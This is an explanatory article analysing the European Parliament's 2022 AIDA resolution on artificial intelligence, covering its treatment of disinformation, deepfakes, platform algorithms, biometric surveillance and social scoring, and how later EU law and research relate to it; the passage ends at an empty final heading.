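# The European Parliament's AIDA report on AI, democracy, disinformation and fundamental rights

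## What is the AIDA report, and what force does it have?

The AIDA report is a non-binding statement on artificial intelligence (AI) that the European Parliament adopted on 3 May 2022. It is named after the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age, which prepared it. Its 304 numbered paragraphs cover hospitals, power grids, venture capital and weapons as well as elections and surveillance, and ten of them form a chapter on democracy. The report is not part of the European Union's lawmaking process. Parliament, the Union's directly elected chamber, makes law jointly with the Council, where the national governments sit, and almost always on a proposal from the European Commission, the Union's executive.

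### A committee with an economic brief

Parliament created the committee in June 2020 with 33 members and a twelve-month term. Under Parliament's *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence*, the members were to analyse the future impact of AI on the EU economy, examine the difficulties of deploying it, and study the strategies of countries outside the Union. They were then to give a roadmap of common goals to the standing committees, which deal with legislation. The mandate covers thirteen fields, including skills, tourism, energy and e-government, but not democracy or fundamental rights.

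Online platforms had no obvious place in it either. Renew Europe, the liberal political group, had hoped to extend the committee's work to digital business, but Agence Europe's *Group chairs reach agreement on special committees* has the leaders of the groups settling on the narrower subject. (A political group is an alliance of members by political family, across countries.)

Democracy became a topic of the report through the committee's hearings. The committee first met in September 2020 and elected Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of Renew Europe, as chair, according to the European Parliament's *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work*. On 15 April 2021 it held a joint hearing on AI and democracy with INGE, Parliament's special committee on foreign interference in democratic processes, and in June it issued a working paper, "AI and the Future of Democracy". The committee's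 working papers typically summarised a hearing and then gave each political group space for comments. Members later chose six "case studies" for the report from the main topics of the hearings, including the future of democracy.

In February 2022, INGE finished its own report, the European Parliament's *Report on foreign interference in all democratic processes in the European Union* (2022). This division of labour probably partly explains why the AIDA report covers disinformation only briefly, though the AIDA report does not cite INGE's.

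Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), was the rapporteur, the member who drafts a report and negotiates its wording with shadow rapporteurs from the other groups. His text, the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021), is dated 2 November 2021 and runs to 37 pages. The version that the committee adopted on 22 March 2022 runs to 65. Parliament had by then extended the committee's mandate, which was due to end on 23 March, one day after the vote, according to the minutes of that meeting (European Parliament, 2022). The full Parliament adopted the text by a large majority on 3 May.

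The committee's version is the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022), numbered A9-0088/2022. The adopted resolution is numbered P9_TA(2022)0140, and its Polish edition in the Official Journal is the European Parliament's *Sztuczna inteligencja w epoce cyfrowej* (2022). The definitions of AI and paragraphs 85 to 92, which make up most of the democracy chapter, have the same numbers and substance in both. The committee's version also contains an explanatory statement, for which Voss alone is responsible and on which Parliament did not vote. In it, he links the economic brief to the political one, arguing that if Europe falls further behind in AI, others will set the standards and AI will be used in ways that threaten Europe's security, "including surveillance, disinformation and social scoring".

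### What an own-initiative report can do

An own-initiative report is one that Parliament writes without being asked. It states a political position and creates no rights or duties for anyone outside Parliament. No company has to change a product because of it, no court can enforce it, and neither the Commission nor the Council has to act on it. The only binding instruction in the text is in the last paragraph, where Parliament tells its President to forward the resolution to the Commission and the Council.

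Parliament has a stronger instrument under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A majority of all its members can request a legislative proposal from the Commission, which must give reasons if it declines. Parliament used this power in October 2020, when it sent the Commission recommendations on the ethics of AI and on civil liability for it. The AIDA report is of the ordinary, weaker kind. It could hardly have used Article 225, since much of what members wanted was beyond the reach of EU legislation. In paragraph 120 they concede that the Union "does not have the legislative power" to deal with every point in their roadmap, and they recommend high-level political discussions instead. Their model is the Lisbon agenda of 2000, an economic reform programme that they write kept up pressure on national governments despite criticism.

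A resolution with broad support can influence legislation. The Commission can see from it what Parliament is likely to accept, and members can quote it as an agreed text when they negotiate laws. It is hard to establish how much influence the AIDA resolution had, because the relevant laws were already under way.

The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, which sets the duties of online platforms, in December 2020, four months before the hearing on democracy. It proposed the AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, on 21 April 2021, six days after that hearing and more than six months before Voss completed his draft. By the plenary vote, negotiators for Parliament and the Council had reached political agreement on the Digital Services Act. The AIDA text does not mention the Digital Services Act, although it twice mentions the Digital Markets Act, the companion law on competition. It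 cites the AI Act proposal but misdates it to May 2021 in paragraph 103.

Similarities between the report and the final AI Act are therefore poor evidence that the report influenced the law. If a passage from 2022 resembles an article of the Act, both may come from the Commission's proposal or from its White Paper of February 2020, which members say they agree with in paragraph 131.

Voss's own group, the EPP Group, makes a bolder claim. In a brochure on the committee's conclusions, published after the arrival of ChatGPT, it says that the AIDA roadmap "strongly shaped the Parliament's stances on AI" and that the group's approach "greatly influenced" the AI Act. The brochure advertises the party's record to voters, and some of its examples prove little. The group takes credit for regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings in which developers can test systems) and for people's ability to know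 when they are dealing with an AI system, but the Commission's proposal of April 2021 already provided for both. The definition of AI is a more plausible example of AIDA's influence. The Commission had tied its definition to an annexed list of techniques. AIDA recommended in paragraph 132 that legislators take inspiration from the concepts of the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), and the final Act follows the OECD's wording more closely, although AIDA was only one of several advocates for this approach.

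Any influence the report had on the AI Act most plausibly came through two members who worked on both. Tudorache, the committee's chair, and Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who sat on it, were also Parliament's co-rapporteurs on the AI Act. Both voted for the AIDA report in committee on 22 March 2022, and they published their draft amendments to the AI Act a month later, before the plenary had voted on the AIDA text. They will have carried what they learned on the committee into their work on the Act. But if they already held the report's views, they would have brought them to the Act without any special committee.

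### Where the passages lie, and how to read the verbs

The text has an introduction, the six case studies, a comparison of the EU with the United States and China, a long "Roadmap" of recommendations and a conclusion. The democracy chapter is one of the case studies, but the Roadmap has no matching section, so members' requests on democracy and rights are spread across headings such as research, trust and law enforcement.

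| Paragraphs | Chapter | Matter | Firmest verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54–55 | External policy and security | Bots, fake accounts, manipulation of elections, deepfakes | warns |
| 80–81 | Labour market | Surveillance at work and in schools | condemns |
| 85–94 | The future of democracy | Pace of law-making, biometrics, scoring of citizens, platforms, bias | condemns |
| 209 | Talent | Public education on recommendation engines, targeted advertising and deepfakes | calls for |
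| 215 | Research | Avoiding public funding for mass surveillance and social scoring | calls on |
| 225 | Society and AI | AI that respects democratic principles and does not interfere with elections | calls for |
| 270–274 | Law enforcement | Police use of AI, human oversight, means of redress | urges |

The report doesn't define most of its terms, so the usual senses apply. Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive. A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI to look or sound authentic. A recommender system is the software a platform uses to choose and rank what each user sees. Profiling means inferring a person's traits, interests or likely behaviour from data about them. Remote biometric identification, the AI Act's term, means identifying people at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing a bodily feature such as the face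 with a database; members of AIDA used the looser term "biometric recognition". Social scoring, called "normative citizen scoring" in paragraph 89, means rating people on their behaviour or character in ways that affect how others treat them.

A resolution of the European Parliament is formally a single sentence with "The European Parliament" as its subject. The verb in each clause shows how far members were willing to commit themselves. They use "notes", "observes" or "points out" to record a state of affairs, "stresses", "highlights" or "underlines" to add emphasis, and "believes" or "is of the opinion" to offer a judgement. "Condemns" expresses the strongest disapproval but does not request action. Requests range from the mild "suggests" and "recommends" to the firm "calls on" and "urges", often with a named addressee.

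No rule fixes this scale, and drafters probably sometimes change a verb just to avoid repeating it. A soft verb can also introduce a demand. In paragraph 91, members stress "the importance of strong transparency obligations", which is clearly a wish for rules, though they do not specify who should write them or what platforms should disclose. The choice of verb still matters in practice because, under a 2010 agreement between the two institutions, the Commission tells Parliament in writing, within three months of a resolution, what it has done about the specific requests addressed to it. A clause that begins with "stresses" makes no specific request for the Commission to answer.

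The democracy chapter is weak by that measure. Its ten paragraphs contain warnings, concerns and one condemnation, of EU companies that sell biometric systems to authoritarian regimes, but none uses "calls on" or "urges". Any requests Parliament made of others about democracy are elsewhere in the text.

### Regulating uses according to risk

The report's general approach is to regulate how people use AI and leave the technology itself largely alone. According to paragraph 19, legal requirements should vary with an application's risk, which depends on how likely it is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. Members want full human oversight and regulatory intervention where a use poses a high risk to fundamental rights. In paragraph 133, they divide uses into "high-risk" ones, which need strict additional safeguards, and "low-risk" ones, for which telling users and consumers about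 the system may often be enough. They consider most existing systems low-risk, and give automatic translation and repetitive factory robots as examples.

Under paragraph 134, legislators should decide whether AI is high-risk by looking at its concrete use and context, and at the nature, probability, severity and possible irreversibility of the expected harm. For example, the same face-matching program can unlock a phone for its owner or pick a demonstrator out of a crowd, and a rule about the software itself would treat both uses alike.

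The method suits harms to identifiable people better than harms to democracy. Paragraph 133 mentions "individual and/or societal risk", but under paragraph 134 harm counts only if it breaches fundamental rights or health and safety rules. A recommender system that slowly coarsens public debate may not breach any particular person's rights, and its effects are hard to estimate in advance. The two-class scheme also has no category for uses that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards, although the Commission's proposal had already listed prohibited practices.

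Paragraphs 85 and 86 are also in tension over how much evidence legislators need before they act. In paragraph 85, members observe that AI develops too fast for policymakers to understand new applications properly, and that even expert forecasts differ. They conclude that legislators should take account of the precautionary principle, which allows public authorities to act against a plausible serious harm before the science has settled. In paragraph 86, they require "an exhaustive analysis of proportionality and necessity" before regulation, so that the law does not hamper innovation and competitiveness.

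These positions are formally compatible, since the Commission's guidance on precaution has required proportionate measures since 2000. They are hard to follow together in practice, because an exhaustive analysis needs knowledge that policymakers, according to paragraph 85, do not have. People who wanted early rules on political deepfakes and people who wanted to wait could quote adjacent paragraphs in support.

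### AI as a narrow tool

This approach rests on a view of AI that has not lasted. In paragraph 12 members treat AI as an umbrella term for machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by humans, with varying autonomy, and that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions from data. That description has held up well enough. But in paragraph 15 they say that current AI can handle only well-specified problems in particular niches, such as chess and image recognition, and that it remains "no more than a tool that provides recommendations and predictions". In paragraph 16 they call general AI and superintelligence hypothetical and report doubts about whether such systems are possible.

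Both paragraphs are now out of date. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about seven months after the plenary vote, and a single model can now converse, write software, interpret images and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The claim about niches was already doubtful when members wrote it, since OpenAI's GPT-3 had been handling a wide range of language tasks since 2020. The rest of paragraph 16 holds up better. In it, members argue that legislators should deal with the harm existing systems already do, such as racial and sex discrimination, whatever one thinks of future systems.

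The outdated picture also weakens the method that members based on it. Classifying systems by use requires knowing each system's use beforehand. A general-purpose model can draft a school essay or a thousand false news stories, and the negotiators of the AI Act ended up writing separate rules for such models.

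## What does the report say about disinformation, deepfakes and platform algorithms?

The AIDA report covers disinformation in two chapters. The chapter on external policy and security blames hostile states, which spread it with bots and fake accounts, while the chapter on democracy blames large platforms, which carry it and profit from the attention that divisive material attracts.

### Foreign powers, bots and deepfakes

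In paragraph 54, members list what a hostile power could do with AI short of open war. It could use bots (automated accounts) or fake social media profiles to spread disinformation, "pollute the political debate and favour extremist groups", or manipulate elections to destabilise democracies. Members present these only as possibilities, cite no cases or figures, and make no request there. The closest request is in paragraph 283, where they urge national governments to denounce foreign-supported cyberattacks and name those responsible. They add that the Union can cut aid to countries behind disinformation campaigns or impose sanctions on them.

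In paragraph 55, Members worry that convincing deepfakes lead people to doubt "the authenticity of all digital content", including genuine recordings. Even if no particular fake fools anyone, a politician caught on tape can dismiss the tape once people know that such fakes exist. Bentzen (2025), in *Information manipulation in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, uses the established term for this advantage, the "liar's dividend". Paragraph 55 proposes transparency as the remedy, but this only partly solves the problem, because labelling fakes relies on honest makers and does not show that a recording is real when its subject disowns it.

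In March 2022, the month of the committee's vote, a deepfake of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, appeared to order the country's soldiers to surrender. Bentzen also cites later audio clips from Slovakia's 2023 election, in which an opposition leader seemed to discuss electoral fraud and higher beer prices. These cases don't prove that deepfakes decide elections. In 2024, "cheap fakes", made with conventional editing, were still more common than deepfakes. The share of fact-checking articles about uses of AI then grew, reaching 10% in August 2025 among those counted by the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of researchers and fact-checkers. That percentage partly reflects what fact-checkers chose to examine.

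The report mentions deepfakes in paragraphs 55, 91 and 209, but none of these paragraphs covers their most common use, non-consensual pornography. A 2023 survey that Bentzen cites classed 98% of deepfake videos online as such pornography, and 99% of the people targeted were women. These videos can also affect democracy by deterring women from speaking in public or standing for office.

### Profiles, clicks and divisive posts

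In paragraph 90, Members note that the dominant platforms control access to information and also use AI to learn about people's identity, behaviour and past decisions. They believe that this profiling creates an imbalance of power and "systemic risks", meaning risks that come from how the whole system works rather than from a single abuse. Parliament's press office listed this second among the headline points in its release on the committee vote, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial intelligence*.

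The AIDA report says in paragraph 91 that machine learning makes it possible to use personal data to "manipulate unaware voters" with personalised and convincing messages. A campaign might infer from browsing habits that one voter fears crime and another fears rising rents, and have software write to each about that fear. Only the targeted voter sees each message, so opponents and journalists have little chance to answer it.

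In paragraph 92, members say AI could limit the spread of fake news and hate speech, although tests of its grasp of context had "so far shown poor results". They also see a commercial obstacle, because platforms earn their money from engagement (clicks, comments, shares and time spent) and divisive language may increase it.

The figures in this example are invented. A platform shows each of two posts to 10,000 users. One post explains a city budget, and 2% of users click on it or comment. The other calls the mayor's supporters traitors, and 6% do. If each reaction keeps a user on the site long enough to see one more advertisement, the budget post brings 200 extra advertising views and the insult brings 600. A recommender system trained to predict engagement will learn to rank the insult higher, without anyone at the company deciding to promote insults. If a moderator replaces the insult with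 the budget post, the platform loses 400 advertising views.

Members conclude that removing content would be "in direct conflict" with the platforms' business model. This is a little too strong, because advertisers dislike appearing beside ugly content and it drives some users away. The incentive to leave posts up is probably strongest when they are hostile but lawful, since platforms have no legal duty to remove them.

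European campaigns show something like this pattern. Democracy Reporting International's *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025) compiles the organisation's monitoring of six national elections and the European elections between 2023 and 2025. In Poland's 2025 presidential race, the centrist Szymon Hołownia posted the most, largely neutral campaign material, but got comparatively little engagement. Sławomir Mentzen and Karol Nawrocki, whom the monitors class as far-right, got much more per post, largely through attacks on opponents and xenophobic statements. There were exceptions, such as the leaders of Poland's far-right Confederation party, who posted constantly in 2023 to little effect. Only 0.60% of posts in eight countries during the 2024 European campaign contained toxic language, though the monitors looked at official accounts and left out comment sections. Figures like these cannot show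 how much of the engagement came from the platforms' ranking and how much from what audiences liked.

### What members took from the hearing

Much of the reasoning in paragraphs 90 to 92 comes from the hearing of 15 April 2021, in places almost word for word. The committee's working paper, *AI and the Future of Democracy* (European Parliament, 2021), summarises the argument of Aza Raskin, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, that Google, Facebook and Twitter know more about a person's identity and "decisional history" than doctors, lawyers or bankers do. Members kept the phrase "decisional history" in paragraph 90 but dropped the comparison. The comparison could have supported a similar rule for platforms, since doctors and lawyers owe a duty of loyalty to the people whose secrets they hold.

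The passage on engagement draws on research about the abuse of politicians online, presented by Yannis Theocharis, a political scientist at the Technical University of Munich. He discussed automated moderation, automated replies, and prompts that ask users to reconsider before they post. He also said that definitions of hate speech differ between countries and platforms, so there is little agreement on what software should filter. The report mentions only that software handles context poorly, a problem that better software might fix without settling the disagreement over definitions.

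On the question of who spreads disinformation, members departed from the experts. Alex Stamos, director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, said that domestic actors were responsible for the vast majority of it. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, a professor of political communication at Oxford, said that small and highly partisan minorities consume and pass on much of it, and that fake news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media consumption. He also cited a survey of internet users in 20 EU countries. In it, 38% named their own government, domestic politicians or national parties as the most worrying source of false or misleading information. (The working paper describes this 38% as "the majority of respondents".)

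Paragraph 91 nevertheless names foreign interference and no domestic politicians. Its list of "propaganda, trolling and harassment" closely resembles Nielsen's list of problems other than fake news, but it omits his survey finding. The emphasis on foreign interference is defensible. Stamos himself described operations that introduce an idea into public debate for domestic elites to amplify, and foreign operators who work through local proxies. The hearing was also held jointly with the committee on foreign interference. Members may have found it easier to support a paragraph about foreign powers because it accused none of them, though this is conjecture.

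Later monitoring fits Stamos's view better than paragraph 91. Democracy Reporting International describes coordinated fake accounts and foreign influence as persistent threats, but limited in quantity. Domestic actors also used some of the new techniques quite openly. During Germany's 2025 election, about 7% of Facebook and Instagram posts by accounts of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland contained AI-generated material.

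The working paper attributes the 0.15% figure to the Reuters Institute, but it comes from a study in *Science Advances*, *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (2020), by Jennifer Allen and colleagues. They combined panel data on what Americans watched on television and viewed on computers and phones between 2016 and 2018, and measured the time spent with publishers that earlier lists had identified as sources of fake news. News of every kind took up about 14% of media time, so fake news was roughly a hundredth of news consumption. The method does not count false claims in politicians' speeches or on mainstream channels, and an average does not show how much fake news the heaviest users consumed. The study is good evidence that fabricated news sites reached few Americans, but it provides little evidence about political lying in general, or about Europe.

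Anna Bulakh, director of the company Disinfo.Tech, gave the hearing a far more alarming estimate, that the number of deepfake videos online rose from 14,000 in 2019 to about 4 billion in 2020. These cannot be counts of the same thing. The lower figure matches a 2019 survey by the Dutch firm Deeptrace, which found 14,678 videos, 96% of them pornographic. The 2023 survey that Bentzen cites found growth of 550% since 2019, which would give some 91,000 videos after four years. Bulakh's total for 2020 is more than 40,000 times that. The 4 billion probably includes every clip made with face-swapping apps, since the working paper links the rise to viral apps. Members sensibly wrote only of "the rise in deepfakes", without giving a figure.

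### Requests that stop short of the algorithm

Members ask for little in response to all this. In paragraph 91 they call for effective enforcement of transparency obligations, but they don't specify the obligations. Their firmest wording is in paragraph 225, where they call for the EU to ensure that AI does not "improperly interfere with elections" or help spread disinformation. They don't say how the EU should do this. Much also depends on the meaning of "improperly", since every campaign tries to influence an election.

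In paragraph 209, the AIDA report says that schools and courses should make people aware of recommendation engines, targeted advertising, social media algorithms and deepfakes, and it calls for support for AI literacy courses open to all citizens. This kind of education puts the burden on users, who still cannot find out why a particular post reached them even if they understand how ranking works. The report's most specific passage on countering disinformation is paragraph 176, which recommends an EU communication strategy to address rumours about 5G mobile networks.

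The report proposes no specific rules for platforms' recommender systems in the Union, though it notes in paragraph 101 that China has introduced some. At the hearing, Karen Kornbluh of the German Marshall Fund had given members a reason to propose such rules. She said that platforms tend to remove flagrant falsehoods only after these have gone viral, when moderation comes too late. Members may have thought that the Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act already dealt with the matter, since it contained duties on ranking, risk assessment and access to data for researchers.

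### What experiments have found since

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested the claim about feeds directly in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), with 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved them down the feed for some participants and up for others. Those who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder.

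*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) describes a longer trial, in which Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several current issues, but their hostility towards the other party did not measurably change. People who moved the other way did not become less conservative, apparently because the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists whose posts they kept seeing. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election, found that three months of chronological feeds had no detectable effect on polarisation.

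Together, the trials support paragraph 92's central point that ranking can affect political attitudes. The effects are small for each person and depend on the platform and the outcome measured, but a platform's ranking applies to all its users at once. The trials also suggest that an off switch for the algorithm may be a weak remedy.

Paragraph 91 looks half right. Members worried about AI using voters' personal data, but the greater danger seems to be AI that can fluently produce a large number of claims. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. The models changed opinions, but tailoring arguments to personal data added less than a percentage point on average. Packing a conversation with factual claims worked much better, and the methods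 that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for real candidates. A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and effects on opposition voters in Canada and Poland were around ten points. Effects in a real campaign could be smaller, because most voters won't agree to talk to a chatbot as the participants did, or larger, because today's models are more capable than those tested, which dated from 2025 or earlier.

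Moderation has changed most since 2022. The language model in Piccardi's trial assessed the tone of political posts while people scrolled, a task close to the one members thought AI did poorly. But moderation systems are still inconsistent. In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes compared seven of them using more than 1.3 million synthetic sentences. The systems often disagreed on whether the same sentence was hate speech, and the disagreement varied with the group under attack. Theocharis's problem of definitions therefore remains, even though the software is far better at interpreting text. Members' demand for "strong evidence" before anyone relies on such tools, a condition the Social Democrats had set out after the hearing, still looks justified.

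### The law in December 2026

The Digital Services Act contains the duties on ranking that the AIDA report lacks. All online platforms except the smallest must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. These large platforms must assess systemic risks each year, including risks to civic discourse and elections, and reduce them, if necessary by changing their algorithms. Independent auditors check their compliance, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

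The Commission has been slower to enforce the rules on ranking than those on disclosure. In December 2024 it opened a case on TikTok's handling of election risks, including its recommender systems, after Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading blue checkmarks, a deficient archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. In January 2026 the Commission extended an existing investigation of X to cover the platform's move to a recommender system based on its chatbot, Grok. Democracy Reporting International sued X in Berlin after the platform refused its request for data, and the court recognised researchers' right of access under the Act.

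The regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, deals with the targeting described in paragraph 91. Paid political advertisements must carry a label and show who paid for them. Advertisers may target people online only with data that those people supplied themselves and explicitly agreed to share for political advertising. They may not profile people using sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the Union. Campaigns there now depend more on unpaid posts, which are distributed by recommender systems and which the regulation mostly does not cover.

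The AI Act classifies systems intended to influence an election or how people vote as high-risk. The category excludes tools that voters are not directly exposed to, such as software for organising a campaign. A chatbot built to win votes would be included, but a general chatbot that happens to sway a user probably would not, because classification depends on intended purpose. In 2023 Parliament wanted to add the recommender systems of very large platforms to the high-risk list, but the negotiators dropped the idea.

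The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. Its first substantive amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed them, which the National Law Review describes as the amendment's most significant change. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those meant to influence votes, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). France's presidential election in spring 2027 will therefore take place before the duties apply. In the recitals, legislators also made the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits the starting point for assessing AI embedded in very large platforms.

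Members hinted at labelling deepfakes in paragraph 55, and EU law now requires it. *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026, companies that make or use AI have had to label content that looks authentic but is not. Providers must also mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form, though those whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to do so. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. People who make deepfakes for personal, non-professional purposes do not have to label them, and foreign intelligence services are unlikely to comply with the requirement.

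The 2026 amendment also bans "nudification" tools from 2 December 2026. The ban covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if it markets a system for that purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break it only if they set out to make such material. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of turnover. This is the EU's strictest rule on deepfakes, and it covers a subject the AIDA report does not address.

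The EU has since weakened its rules on AI literacy. The original AI Act required companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of it. The EU now requires only measures to support its development, which need not guarantee that anyone reaches a given level. Neither version created the courses for all citizens that members wanted in paragraph 209. The European Democracy Shield, a strategy that the Commission presented in November 2025, includes support for media literacy and fact-checkers but places no new legal duties on platforms. It also provides for a European Centre for Democratic Resilience to help EU institutions and willing national governments share warnings about disinformation and foreign manipulation.

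## What does the report say about surveillance, biometric identification and social scoring?

The AIDA report condemns only two practices outright, and both involve surveillance: monitoring employees with AI, and the sale of biometric systems by European firms to authoritarian regimes. But it supports police use of AI inside the Union, with safeguards, and does not ask for a ban on identifying people by their faces in public places, although Parliament had called for tight limits on the practice seven months earlier.

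### Biometric data and mass surveillance

Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as the distance between the eyes or the rhythm of a walk, that software can use to recognise them. In paragraph 87, the European Parliament says that using AI to acquire such data could be "intrusive and damaging or beneficial" for individuals and the public. It gives no example of either.

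In paragraph 88, members write that some AI technologies automate the processing of information on an unprecedented scale, which "paves the way for mass surveillance". Cameras have filmed streets for decades, but officers had to watch the footage, which limited how many people the police could follow. Software largely removes that limit. Members name privacy and data protection as the rights most at risk. They don't mention freedom of assembly, which is odd in a chapter on democracy, since people may stay away from a demonstration if they expect the police to identify them.

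### Citizen scoring

In paragraph 89, members observe that many authoritarian regimes use AI to monitor and rank their citizens or restrict their movement. They object to "any form of normative citizen scoring by public authorities", especially in policing, border control and the courts, and to its use by companies and private individuals. They say such scoring takes away people's autonomy and privacy, risks discrimination and is "not in line with European values".

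That last phrase is weaker than Parliament's earlier position. In *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police*, a resolution of 6 October 2021, Parliament backed a ban on large-scale scoring and called such scoring by public authorities incompatible with fundamental rights. The AIDA text covers more offenders but contains no call for a ban. Its scope is also broader than that of the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, which, according to slides published by the Council of the EU, prohibits social scoring only "by public authorities".

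In paragraph 102, Members say that China exports its surveillance practices and its "social scoring system". China's social credit system consists mostly of official blacklists and compliance records, many of them about companies. Some cities have run points schemes for residents, but there is no single score for every citizen. The warning about exports is therefore more accurate for surveillance cameras and software than for social scoring.

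### Workers and schoolchildren

In paragraph 80, MEPs condemn the growing use of AI to monitor people at work, often without their knowledge, "let alone their consent". They say the practice "should not be allowed" because it abuses workers' privacy and dignity and harms their mental health.

The members' recommendations are softer. In paragraph 203, they ask the Commission and national governments to protect workers from "undue surveillance practices", which implies that some surveillance is acceptable, and they want employers to inform and consult staff before introducing AI. An employer who consulted staff and then openly logged every keystroke would go against paragraph 80 but could perhaps satisfy paragraph 203. In paragraph 205, members also call for legislation on AI in the workplace.

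The AIDA report describes a similar risk in schools, where it says AI systems are undermining children's fundamental rights. But paragraph 81 also lists a more accurate understanding of threats to children as a benefit, and it calls only for close examination and safeguards.

The AI Act later banned the use of AI to infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Other monitoring at work can remain lawful.

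### Police, research money and biased data

In paragraph 270, members stress the importance of AI in helping police to "identify and counter criminal activity". In paragraph 271, they acknowledge that misuse of AI can lead to automated discrimination and leave people with little recourse. They urge national governments to require "meaningful human oversight" and to guarantee a remedy for anyone subject to a decision made by AI.

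Both safeguards have limits for surveillance. Members warn in paragraph 57 that people may trust AI more than their own judgement, and that keeping a human in the loop is not always feasible. An officer who gets an alert on a phone, for example, may be inclined to believe it. A right to a remedy helps someone whom the police have stopped by mistake, but it does little for the thousands of people whose faces a camera has scanned without their knowledge, because they have no decision to contest.

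The report's firmest request on mass surveillance and social scoring is in paragraph 215, where members call on the Commission and national governments to avoid funding research programmes that pose an unacceptable risk to fundamental rights, including systems for such surveillance or scoring. The October 2021 resolution had cited an example, iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded "smart lie-detection system" that analysed travellers' facial movements. Researchers tested it in Hungary, Latvia and Greece.

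Members say in paragraphs 93 and 94 that AI systems may be biased if training data represents vulnerable groups poorly, developers define the task in a biased way, or the system learns discrimination that already exists in society. They recommend technical controls and say that AI can also reduce discrimination. They claim that one of the most efficient remedies for bias is to make as much non-personal data as possible available for training.

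That remedy does little for face recognition, which learns from images of identifiable people. More data may not help with policing either. The European Parliament had pointed out in October 2021 that police records reflect where officers have looked for crime. If they have patrolled one district more heavily than another, a larger set of records will repeat the imbalance.

### The missing ban

The AIDA report uses the words "facial recognition" only in the title of a study listed among its sources. It also lists the October 2021 resolution but never discusses its content, which was considerably stricter.

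News coverage simplified that resolution. Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls for permanent ban on facial recognition in public spaces* matches what many supporters said, but the text makes several different demands. In paragraph 31, members asked the Commission to ban police processing of biometric data "that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces", and to take governments to court if necessary. In paragraph 27, they called for a moratorium on police use of face recognition to identify people, except victims of crime. It would last until the technology met fundamental-rights standards and gave unbiased results, the law contained strict safeguards, and there was evidence that the police needed the technology. Members demanded a permanent prohibition on automated recognition in public only for other features, such as gait and voice. Rogal (2021), in *MEPs back ban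 on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance*, described the demand on faces more carefully, as a ban "at least in the form of mass surveillance".

The AIDA report contains neither the ban nor the moratorium. The political reasons belong with the disagreements between the groups.

### Why the kind of matching matters

Face recognition covers several tasks, and the arguments for a ban do not apply equally to all of them. Verification compares one face with one stored image, as when a camera at an airport gate checks a traveller against their passport photograph. Identification searches a database for a match. Police can do this live, as people walk past, or later, using recorded footage.

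Searching for a face in a database produces far more false alarms than checking it against one passport photo, because every extra face in the database is another chance of a wrong match. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people pass through a station in a day, ten of them are on a police list of 1,000 faces, and the cameras recognise nine of the ten. Suppose the software also wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. Each innocent passer-by is compared with 1,000 faces, so the chance of a false alarm is about one in 1,000. The system would produce nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones that day. With a list of 10,000 faces, it would produce about 1,000 false alerts. At a passport gate, the same software makes one comparison per traveller, so an impostor with someone else's passport would pass about once in a million attempts.

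In the October 2021 resolution, members noted that false alerts can outnumber correct ones "by far", even when the error rate is small. Good systems are more accurate than the one in this example. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software used by London's Metropolitan Police and reported in 2023 that it wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 when the watchlist held 10,000 faces. At that rate, the imaginary station would still have more false alerts than correct ones, at 17 false alerts a day.

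### The case for and against a ban

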